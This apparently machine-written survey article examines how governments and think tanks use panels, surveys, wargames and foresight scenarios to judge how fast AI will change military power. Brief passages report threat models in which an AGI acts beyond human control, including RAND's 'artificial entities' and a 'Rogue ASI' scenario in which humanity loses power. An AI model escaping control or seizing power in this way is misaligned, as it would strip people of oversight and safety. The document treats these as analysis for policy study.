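# Workshops, surveys and wargames on how fast AI will change military power

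## What the exercises ask and the forms they take

Since 2016, and far more often since 2023, governments, think tanks and forecasting groups have asked defense specialists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers how soon advanced AI will change military power. They have used advisory panels, workshops, crisis games, questionnaires and forecasting exercises in which people estimate the probability of events happening by given dates. The answers differ widely, and much of the disagreement is between two groups of experts.

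Many defense analysts expect AI to change armed forces over decades. They compare it with electricity or the combustion engine, which became useful to armies only after years of new equipment, training and reorganization. Many AI-risk researchers, who often expect rapid progress, think the balance between great powers could be upset within years by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In their view, the first state to have AGI could use it to build still better AI and gain an insurmountable lead before its rivals could respond.

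Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity, arguing that it is more like an enabling technology than a particular weapon. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz adds that AI's many civilian and military uses limit first-mover advantage, the lasting military or political gain for the state that gets there first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who holds the opposite view. He wrote in 2024 that militaries without superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that a lead of months could be decisive if progress were fast enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also warn that AI could rupture the balance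 of power.

Views differ within both groups. Among security scholars, Zweibelson (2026), writing for the Marine Corps University Press in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to surpass human cognition within a decade and to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

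*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected answers from 111 national-security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 63 percent expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. But they said military use was limited by workforce literacy, data architecture and the speed of acquisition, not by the technology. They thus combined expectations about AI typical of AI-risk researchers with a view of the armed forces typical of defense analysts. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not representative of the officer corps. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey.

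### Three kinds of pace

People can hold both opinions at once because military AI pace, the speed at which AI changes military power, has three parts: capability pace (what AI systems can do), fielding pace (when forces use them) and effect pace (when the balance between states shifts). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, similarly separates the timelines for AGI in general into capability, deployment and the transformation of society.

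Militaries can be slow to field AI for reasons that have little to do with the technology. They have to fit new tools into old systems, get through long acquisition processes and restructure their units, and according to *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) this is often harder than innovating. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities in the Pentagon under President Biden, also worried that American companies might lead in breakthroughs while the US government lags in adoption, and that China might make the breakthroughs later but adopt them faster.

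Militaries can also field AI quickly. In the same interview, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, described Ukrainian attack drones that use AI to steer themselves over the last few hundred meters. An average pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time without this aid, and more than 80 percent of the time with it and about half an hour of training. But the aid is a narrow addition to a weapon already in mass use in wartime, so it is weak evidence about how fast a peacetime military would reorganize around something as broad as AGI.

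The two groups differ most on effect. For example, two people may agree that an AI system that finds software flaws exists or soon will, but disagree about its effect. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of a well-known fast-progress scenario, names cyberwarfare as one of the first AI skills that will matter in geopolitics. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that incidents in July and August 2026 had already shown AI hacking autonomously from start to finish.

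The first person then reasons that the side with the system could break into everything its rival depends on. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described the extreme case to US senators as a "splendid first cyber strike", one that leaves the enemy completely unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. The defender could use a similar system to find and repair its own flaws, but repairs need approval. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that fast progress helps attackers more where bureaucracy determines the speed of defense.

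The second person accepts that such a system could exist but doubts that its strike would succeed. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) grants that AGI might wage cyberwar far better than people do, but argues that this would fall well short of leaving an enemy defenseless. Militaries keep critical networks physically separate from the internet, and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around these "air gaps". Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled the country. A victim with nuclear weapons could also still use them. But people planned and ran the attacks on Ukraine, so that evidence cannot settle what a much faster attacker might do. Air gaps have also been breached before, when the Stuxnet worm reached isolated machines in an Iranian nuclear plant, though Horowitz says this was really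 hard to achieve.

Suppose, for illustration, that both people see an 80 percent chance that the system exists by 2030 and a 75 percent chance that, if it does, a great power fields it within two years. Both then put the chance of fielding at 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 percent. The first person sees a 50 percent chance that fielding it would overturn the balance with a rival, and the second sees a 2 percent chance, so their overall estimates are 30 percent and 1.2 percent. A questionnaire that covered only the date of the capability would record the same answer from both.

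### The instruments

Organizers have used eight main instruments, and what comes out of them differs in kind.

| Instrument | What goes in | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | A question from an official sponsor; briefings | Hear evidence and agree on a text | A recommendation |
| Foresight study | Trends, interviews, earlier research | Imagine how the trends might combine | One or more stories about the future |
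| Workshop | A background paper and an agenda | Discuss | Themes and recommendations, which the organizers write up |
| Tabletop exercise | A scripted crisis, often with roles | Respond together, usually without opposing teams | A decision, and a list of what players lacked |
| Wargame | A starting situation, teams and rules | Make moves that change what happens next | A chain of decisions and outcomes |
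| Survey | A questionnaire | Answer individually | Percentages and medians, sometimes probabilities |
| Forecasting platform | A dated question | Enter a probability and revise it as news arrives | A pooled probability |
| Tournament | A fixed set of questions and a deadline | Compete to forecast accurately | Probabilities and, later, accuracy scores |

In every row of the table, someone other than the participants affects how their words become the published result. In a wargame, a control team, or white cell, runs the game and decides what each move achieves, which is called adjudication. On a forecasting platform, the people who write the resolution criteria have similar power, because those rules determine whether the event counts as having happened. Workshops usually run under nonattribution, which lets people repeat a remark but not name the speaker, so an outsider cannot check who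 held which view.

For the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organizers sent out a background paper, held the discussion, and then invited comments on a draft. Their "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They add that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. The finding is a recommendation based on the judgment that AGI within five years is possible. That judgment is much weaker than a probability estimate, since an event with a 2 percent chance is also possible.

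### Why a decision in a game is not a forecast

Games draw the most attention and are the easiest to misread. Their organizers supply a premise that players must accept, such as a rival having just built AGI. The players' choices show how people like them might respond if that happened. Even many repetitions of the game would give no information about how likely the event is or when it might happen, because the organizers settled both in advance.

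Even the conditional reading needs care, because players decide in an afternoon and bear none of the consequences. In *Infinite Potential*, a report on RAND's Day After AGI exercises, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) modestly present gaming as a way to explore a problem whose important factors nobody yet understands. They collect the questions players asked and the capabilities and plans players wished they had.

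Sarma and colleagues advise treating AGI forecasts much as defense planners treat a war over Taiwan, by preparing for what is plausible and consequential without waiting for agreement on its probability. This is sensible for planning, but it means that organizers choose scenarios partly for how demanding they are. A reader who meets ten AGI crises in a row may start to think such crises are likely, when the number mostly reflects what organizers thought worth rehearsing.

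### What counts as AGI

Experts define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can move an answer by decades. Mitre's testimony describes intelligence at or above the human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. Lindsay means a single system that exceeds human cognition in every area. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks. His forecast and Lindsay's near-zero estimate could both prove right, because a system might do most paid computer work and still fall short of people at other tasks.

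Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Framing a single definition differently can shift the median by another ten to 15 years.

The problem of defining AI affects every method, but in different ways. A game designer has to say what the imagined AI can do, so that definition becomes part of the game's premise. Survey respondents who are given only the term "AGI" will each define it for themselves. Members of a panel or workshop can agree on a recommendation while imagining quite different systems; in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, each author could choose a definition. Forecasting platforms and tournaments need a test that an outsider could apply,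 so forecasters predict the result of that test, whether or not it has much to do with military power.

Some writers would drop the threshold. Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the economic impact of AI depends on adoption, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Horowitz doubts there will be one AGI moment, because people tend to stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. But better definitions would resolve only part of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

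### RAND's five problems

Defense institutions have increasingly stopped waiting for an agreed date. RAND began an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, and its leaders, Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" while treating AGI as technically credible. Their paper of February 2025 named five hard national-security problems, which Mitre took to a Senate subcommittee that March:

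1. Wonder weapons: AGI suddenly yields a decisive capability, such as the disarming cyber strike.
2. Systemic shifts: militaries adopt AGI at scale and alter the terms of competition, for example between forces that hide and forces that seek.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI coaches people without training through the steps toward dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: an AGI acts with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, perhaps beyond human control.
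5. Instability: the race itself makes conflict more likely.

The list includes both sides of the dispute. "Wonder weapons" reflects the view of AI-risk researchers, who expect new AI capabilities to change military power almost at once. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that, for a decisive advantage, the leader in AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. It adds that the leader would not necessarily gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually, as industrial technology did. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks undermining nuclear retaliation is out of reach, because nobody could test a disarming strike in the real world and the defender could respond with decoys or other means of delivery. "Systemic shifts" reflects the view of defense analysts. Mitre draws on Horowitz's history of military innovation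 to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to the breakthrough.

Instability follows neither timetable because it depends on what leaders believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might have reason to stop it by force while that was still possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds another source of instability, pervasive uncertainty about who is ahead. On this account, effect pace could outrun fielding pace, because countries could go to war over a weapon that no one has. Horowitz thinks such an attack very unlikely, because before striking a nuclear power the attacker would have to be nearly certain that AGI is a finish line, that second place is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when.

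Progress on one of these problems can worsen another, as Mitre stressed in a talk that NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes. For instance, a state that slows down to keep control of its systems may fear losing the race to a wonder weapon.

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if, in the next few years, a leading laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Officials can work on a question like this through contingency plans and games without agreeing on when such a model might arrive. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* counts hundreds of games so far.

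## Official US advisory panels: the Defense Science Board, JASON and the national commissions

The Pentagon asked scientists about AGI years before RAND began its games. In 2016 it put four questions to JASON, an independent group of scientists, most of them academics, who have advised the US government since 1960. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) described AGI as "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the Defense Department. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing panel that reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Neither panel said when AGI would arrive, largely because of the way such panels work.

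### From the sponsor's order to the press release

The sponsor of a study sets its question in the terms of reference. In November 2014 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the secretary of defense, to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that stood in the way of wider use of autonomous systems. Wider use was already the goal, so the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) looked for obstacles and remedies. Congress gave a similar task to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body it created in 2018. The commission's *Preface* describes its job as recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security.

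JASON's sponsor wrote that "we must develop the science base" for AGI and asked four questions about whether the necessary breakthroughs had already happened. JASON mostly answered no and advised the department to keep its AGI research modest. So a sponsor's wording limits what a panel discusses but does not determine its conclusions. No sponsor asked any of these three panels how many years away a capability was.

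The choice of members further narrows the range of answers a panel gives. The Defense Science Board's study had more than fifty members, including retired generals and admirals, national laboratory staff, and employees of Google, IBM, Amazon, Boeing and Lockheed. None came from an institute that studies extreme risks from AI. The Federation of American Scientists observed in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the Board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

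According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the AI commission's members. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance* names other commissioners from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which sell cloud computing. These commissioners understood the technology, and their companies stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

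Panels then hear briefings. Between February and July 2015, the Defense Science Board heard from research managers, commanders, manufacturers and Frank Kendall, the head of acquisition. JASON heard 17 presentations over three days in the summer of 2016. All were unclassified, and most came from academics. Nobody briefed the group on the Pentagon's own development programs. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had far more help from insiders. Its *Letter from the Executive Director* thanks agencies for lending civilian and military staff and for spending "countless hours" explaining their missions.

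The panels also share people and sources, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. Robert Work briefed the Defense Science Board in 2015 as deputy secretary of defense and later became the AI commission's vice chair. Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory briefed the board for the same study and later sat on the commission. John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave JASON a talk called "A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence", and the commission later cited a document of his with the same title for its account of AI's history.

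The members then have to settle on a text that all or nearly all of them can accept. They can agree on a direction more easily than on a date, and their recommendations also have to look affordable. The Defense Science Board's co-chairs wrote that they had decided against proposing major new programs "given the current budget environment", and they proposed experiments and prototypes instead. Because the members shaped this modest list to fit the budget, it does not show how much the Board expected from autonomy.

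The Board's evidence was also a year old by the time its report was released. The Board stopped gathering evidence in August 2015, the Pentagon cleared the text in June 2016, and Inside Defense's *Defense Science Board sees tipping point autonomous technology* (2016) dates the release to August 2016. During that year, AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players.

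Headline writers can then drop the qualifications that remain in a report. JASON quoted another expert panel's view that AI was not an "imminent" threat to humankind, but IT Pro's headline was *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*.

### What the panels expected AI to do

JASON defined AGI as machines able to perform any task a human might do, and argued that AI's spectacular successes had not been steps toward it. Computers had mastered chess through very fast search, and Go through a mixture of neural networks, search and learning by trial and error, although people had previously thought both games required something like general intelligence. JASON therefore saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to affect AGI only modestly.

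This was a defensible description of the field in 2016, but it was wrong about which research would matter. Five months after JASON published, researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The most general AI systems so far have come from deep learning at a much larger scale. Few people would say that a machine can yet do *any* task a human might do, including physical work, so JASON's doubts about AGI as it defined the term have not been disproved. But it advised the Pentagon to treat AGI as a slow-moving field shortly before the field sped up.

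JASON described a picture of a street musician and noted that no machine of the time could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag. It added that deep learning might well manage this with enough data about human behavior. Chatbots that accept images have been able to discuss such questions since 2023. JASON also wrote that no clear line separated existing abilities from those thought to need general intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with its confidence that progress in existing abilities would do little to advance general intelligence.

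The Defense Science Board sorted capabilities into those available today, those likely in the near term and those that might come in the long term, but gave no dates. It put natural language processing in the near-term group, along with transparent decision logic and "provably correct emergent behavior", meaning a guarantee that many machines acting together will behave as intended. It put general-purpose reasoning and the transfer of skills from one task to another in the long-term group. A decade later, the order looks wrong. Language models can already reason, imperfectly, across many subjects and transfer skills between them, but nobody can reliably explain their decisions or prove how large groups of them will behave.

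Both panels were too optimistic about self-driving cars. The Board expected cars that drive themselves in limited conditions, such as traffic jams in good weather, to enter the market in 2016 and perhaps to be on the road in large numbers by 2017. This was roughly right if it includes driver-assistance systems that a human must constantly watch, but years too early for cars that let the driver look away. Honda leased the first 100 such cars in Japan in 2021. JASON wrote in 2017 that policy, more than technology, was holding self-driving vehicles back, but later in the same report it said their performance was only then becoming acceptable in benign environments.

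By 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, it wrote that "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult" and that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that write almost like humans. The commission, which reported 21 months before ChatGPT appeared, treated more general AI as one research frontier among several.

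### The 2025 target and other claims about fielding

The panels did better on how fast armed forces adopt AI. The Defense Science Board counted more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft in the US military, about 40 percent of all its aircraft, but found that people still operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems remotely. It gave three reasons why commercial progress would not carry over easily to military use. An army cannot arrange a battlefield to suit its robots, as a company can a warehouse. Companies can also leave the hard parts of a job to people, but people may be unable to help a machine behind enemy lines. Finally, companies outside cybersecurity seldom face an opponent trying to make their machines fail.

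The Board reported that preparing the daily master plan for air attacks took 12 hours and, in a large operation, as many as 40 to 50 people. They had to finish a full day before the aircraft flew, so an enemy could wait until the plan was fixed and then do something else. The Board wanted the Air Force's research laboratory to run competitions, at about $25 million a year, until software could produce a new plan within an hour. It set no deadline, so the one-hour figure is a goal and cannot be scored as a forecast.

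JASON thought that autonomous ground vehicles for the army would need "at least a decade of challenging work", because a system that handles 80 percent of cases may be good enough for a commercial product but not for combat. For example, driverless trucks can follow a lead truck with a driver on a highway, but they may run into trouble if a traffic light changes halfway along the convoy, or if the driver takes a wrong turn and the whole column has to reverse. The decade ends in January 2027. Ukraine now uses many ground robots, but people control most of them remotely, so this estimate has held up much better than JASON's remark about civilian cars.

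The clearest dated claim is the call by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for an "AI-ready" Defense Department by 2025. The commission's *AI and Warfare* defines this as a force with baseline digital literacy and with the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commissioners wanted the department to set performance goals and define a common network architecture by the end of 2021. The department was starting from a low base, with most service members using their powerful computers only for slides, spreadsheets and email, according to the commission's *Foundations of Future Defense*. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, also by the commission, sets a 2025 target for the intelligence agencies with nearly the same definition.

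This was a target, not a prediction, but setting it for 2025 implies that the commissioners thought it achievable. The evidence suggests that the department missed it on literacy. In July 2025 *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study by Jensen and Strohmeyer that the Pentagon's AI office supported, still recommended AI education for officers and more computing resources. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* says that efforts to build AI literacy across the department are picking up too slowly. Scale AI sells AI services to the Pentagon and employs Strohmeyer, so the two papers are not independent evidence. But the practitioners whom the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed in 2026 also named workforce literacy as a limit on military use.

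The department came closer on access to software. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use commercial language models. The commission never defined "baseline" literacy with a number, so one could still claim that the department met the target. But a force where most people can use a chatbot is still far from using AI throughout its operations.

### Who would gain, and how soon

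In its best-known phrase, the Defense Science Board said that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, which the co-chairs conceded was "difficult to quantify". They meant that the technology had become useful and widely available, which is a claim about capability and cost. On military effect, they argued that faster decisions would let American forces act before an opponent could respond, but they stressed that allies and adversaries could buy much the same technology. This suggests a continuing contest to adopt it faster, with little room for a lasting first-mover advantage.

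JASON's low estimate of AGI's military relevance rested partly on the Pentagon's plans at the time. The department hoped to gain an advantage over rival great powers through its "Third Offset Strategy", which relied on learning systems, networked autonomous weapons and teams of people and machines. JASON found that none of this depended on AGI. That justifies not making the strategy wait for AGI, but it is a poor reason for thinking AGI unimportant, because a plan built around existing technology will have no place for something that does not exist.

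The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected AI to transform warfare in every domain, though not through any single weapon. In the executive summary of its *Final Report*, the commission wrote that AI is neither one breakthrough, "like a bat-wing stealth bomber", nor a contest like the race to the moon. It also warned that the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade" if it did not act, as quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

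More than halfway through that decade, American companies still make the strongest models. This does not refute the warning, which applied only if the government failed to act. The government did act, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips to China from 2022, so it is very hard to judge whether the warning was right. The warning also concerned leadership in AI, which does not by itself decide the military balance.

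The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI and argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power.

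The commission's view of AGI's effect is close to that of the AI-risk researchers, but it offered much less argument for it. It did not estimate when AGI might be possible or work through how a laboratory's success would become military power. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected soon afterwards that the report contained no evidence that China was running such a race. The historical analogy does not supply the missing argument, because the original Manhattan Project aimed to build a specific weapon, while a government that built AGI would still have to decide what to do with it and then field the result.

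### Inside knowledge and hidden dissent

Critics say consensus reports conceal disagreement, which may be the most useful thing a panel could publish on such an open question. JASON's study is an example. One of its briefers was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, who spoke on "Prospects for General Intelligence". JASON then wrote that claims of existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, but cited no survey of them. It thanked its briefers and absolved them of responsibility for the findings. A reader cannot tell what Russell argued or whether any member of JASON agreed with him.

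The AI commission's votes also reveal little about whether its members agreed on the speed of AI progress. A press release reprinted in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) called the commission's approval unanimous. VentureBeat reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google abstained on two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest. Both accounts can be true if nobody voted against, and abstaining over business interests doesn't indicate a view on how fast AI will progress.

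Defenders of the panels reply that members see information that outsiders cannot, some of it classified. This reply is strong for the panels' judgments about fielding, which have held up well. Only people with access to the staff and the programs could have described how long an air plan takes or how little most troops did with their computers. The reply is weak for judgments about capability. JASON saw nothing secret, and the Defense Science Board's source on self-driving cars was a public page by the Boston Consulting Group. The people who knew most about the frontier worked in companies and universities, and anyone could read much of what they published. For judgments about effect, secret knowledge of a rival's forces could matter a great deal, but readers of a public report that relies on it have to take the conclusion on trust.

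Each side is therefore right about a different kind of pace. A panel is a good source on how slowly the department itself moves. But the Pentagon would have learned more about the speed of AI research from signed individual estimates, with the disagreements left in, than from a consensus text.

### After the reports

The AI commission was temporary and closed in 2021. By early 2026 the Pentagon had merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, its panel of technology executives, into a single Science, Technology and Innovation Board. JASON lost its Pentagon contract in 2019, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons then took over as its sponsor. The US-China commission is permanent and still reports every year.

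In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a much smaller step than the Manhattan Project it had been urged to start. The committee, under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must analyze where advanced AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to AGI, and propose policy for adopting and controlling it. This is closer to a question about timing than anything the earlier sponsors asked. However, the committee's members will have to judge the readiness of institutions they run. The act gave the department until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee and until January 31, 2027 to send Congress the committee's findings, so the report is not yet due.

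## Government foresight reports on AI and future warfare

Foresight teams study how trends might combine over years or decades. Unlike advisory panels, which have to agree on one view, they describe several possible futures in the same report, so readers who expect AI progress to stall and readers who expect superintelligence can both accept it. The drawback is that these teams seldom say which future they expect.

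Foresight teams usually work in four steps. They first scan for trends through reading and interviews. They then pick two or more drivers that are both important and uncertain, and give each a few possible values. They combine these values into scenarios and write a short story about each. Finally, they test policies against every scenario to see which would help in all of them and which in only one.

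### A small example

Suppose a defense ministry wants to plan for 2035. It chooses capability pace and fielding pace as its drivers and lets each be slow or fast. Crossing them gives four futures:

| | Slow fielding | Fast fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | Familiar forces: AI improves little, and armies use it mostly for paperwork | AI everywhere: armies put AI much like today's into most drones, headquarters and supply systems |
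| Fast capability | Stuck in the laboratory: companies have AGI, but armies are still waiting for permission to use it | Rapid overhaul: armies use AGI to plan operations and design weapons soon after its invention |

The ministry can test its policies against each future. Training staff and cleaning up data would help in both futures where AI is fielded quickly, and would shorten the delay in fielding AGI if it were stuck in the laboratory. A huge order of drones with today's AI would suit the "AI everywhere" future but might be obsolete after a rapid overhaul. A contingency plan for a rival's AGI would matter only if AI capability advanced quickly, but it would take little effort to write.

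The grid does not show how likely each future is. A planner who sees a 30 percent chance of fast capability and one who sees an 80 percent chance would draw the same four boxes. Separate estimates for each driver are not enough to work out the likelihoods either. If the chance of fast capability is 30 percent and the chance of fast fielding is 40 percent, the chance of both is 12 percent if the two are independent, but otherwise it could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent. Better AI might speed up fielding by writing the software that armies need, or slow it down by making each system out of date before officials approve it.

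The example also leaves out effect pace, which as a third driver with two values would double the number of futures to eight. Teams with more drivers therefore write up only a few of the combinations, and their choice strongly affects what readers worry about.

### Reports that look decades ahead

The best-known series of this kind is *Global Trends*, which the National Intelligence Council, the US intelligence community's center for long-range analysis, published every four years from 1997. For the March 2021 edition, the Council consulted academics, business leaders, African civil society groups and high school students in Washington. The report began with demographics, the environment, economics and technology, where the Council thought it could make projections with reasonable confidence. It then considered how people and states would respond, which was less certain, and ended with five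 scenarios for 2040 that the Council said were not predictions.

In that edition, *Global Trends 2040*, the Council wrote that AI "will confer strong advantages" on countries that incorporate it into their military systems. It expected AI to improve existing weapons and defenses, and opponents to develop ways of confusing AI systems. The Council did not say when in its twenty-year period any of this would happen. Its claim about advantages is also hard to test, because a defender of the claim could say that any country that bought AI and gained nothing had not really incorporated it.

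*Global Trends 2040* includes AGI in a chart with a timeline that runs to 2060, labelled with a note that its emergence and capability "are unclear". AGI plays no part in the report's scenarios, which are mainly about politics, trade and shared disasters, as titles such as "Renaissance of Democracies", "Separate Silos" and "Tragedy and Mobilization" suggest.

The Council's companion paper, *Future of the Battlefield* (2021), argued that in 1919 one could easily have predicted that aircraft, tanks and submarines would feature in the next great war, since all of them had been used in the last one. It was harder to foresee how each country would use them and which would prevail. This supports the defense analysts' view that knowing what a technology can do is little help in predicting its effect on the balance of power. But AI forecasters are in a worse position, because they do not yet have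 an early version of AGI to study, as forecasters in 1919 had early tanks. The web version, part of the Council's *Deeper Looks* series, added that the spread of advanced weapons could make combat deadlier, "though not necessarily more decisive".

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report* comes closer to describing a sudden upset. In its "Transformational" scenario for 2040, technology changes the distribution of global power more than anyone had thought plausible. However, the breakthroughs are in gene editing and space, and AI is only one of the technologies that make them possible.

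European defense institutions also look far ahead. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2024, runs to 2055 and treats technology as one of six drivers of change. The foreword to the ministry's *FOEs 2040*, a later study of future operating environments, draws on it to warn that the forces at work will be "contradictory in both time and place". NATO's science and technology trends report covers 2025 to 2045 and lists a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology as one of six broad trends. RAND Europe's 2024 study of strategic competition, a short scoping exercise for the UK's defense and foreign ministries, surveyed the risks and opportunities of military AI but did not try to estimate when they would arise.

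These long horizons suit ministries that buy ships and aircraft to last for decades, but they are of little use for settling how fast AI will change military power. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2044 could both endorse a report about the world of 2045, unless it includes dates for the steps along the way.

### Scenarios for 2030

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, looking only seven years ahead. The scenarios differed in what AI could do, who controlled it, how safe it was, how widely people used it and how well countries cooperated. In one, a company releases what it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI falls short of expectations. The scenarios focused more on jobs, misuse and safety than on armies.

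In May 2023 the intelligence assessment staff of Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, called the future of AI "highly uncertain". The staff also warned in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) that unexpected leaps in capability were likely and could lead to strategic surprise. Less than two years later, the same office helped run an exercise that spent most of the day on such leaps.

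### The Ottawa exercise

On March 26, 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted a full-day workshop in Ottawa. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The organizers' report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, came out in 2026. Its lead author, Duncan Cass-Beggs, previously ran strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

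The organizers chose three drivers. AI capability could stall, plateau, continue to grow fast, accelerate to AGI by 2030 or grow exponentially to superintelligence by 2030. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. There could be many leading developers, two or only one. The organizers picked five of the 30 possible combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who has the best systems | Military consequences |
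|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, and more reliable | Many companies and countries | Leading powers pull further ahead of countries without AI, but the balance between superpowers barely changes |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Many, with uneven adoption | A sudden advance, such as a way to find mobile nuclear weapons, could undermine deterrence |
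| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence that people can control | Two or more companies or states | High risk of catastrophic war, though a stable standoff is possible |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence that people can control | One company or state | The owner can dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that people cannot control | Nobody | Humanity loses power or dies out |

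Superintelligence appears in 6 of the 30 combinations but in 3 of the 5 chosen scenarios. The organizers then split two of those three by who owned the superintelligence, so five of the seven group discussions they describe were about it. They said they favored extreme cases, which they considered harder and more neglected. They thought humans were very unlikely to be able to control superintelligence, but included scenarios where they could because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Choosing scenarios this way is reasonable for finding gaps in a government's plans, but it doesn't show that any of the organizers or participants thought superintelligence was likely.

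The organizers skipped AGI because they reasoned that once one human-level system existed, its owners could run many copies at high speed and would reach superintelligence almost at once. AI-risk researchers often make this argument, but it is disputed. Skipping AGI also excluded the future that many defense analysts would find most natural, in which AGI exists for years while armed forces slowly learn to use it. The organizers did not make the rate of adoption one of the drivers, and listed it among the "other variables" that they mostly left out of the grid.

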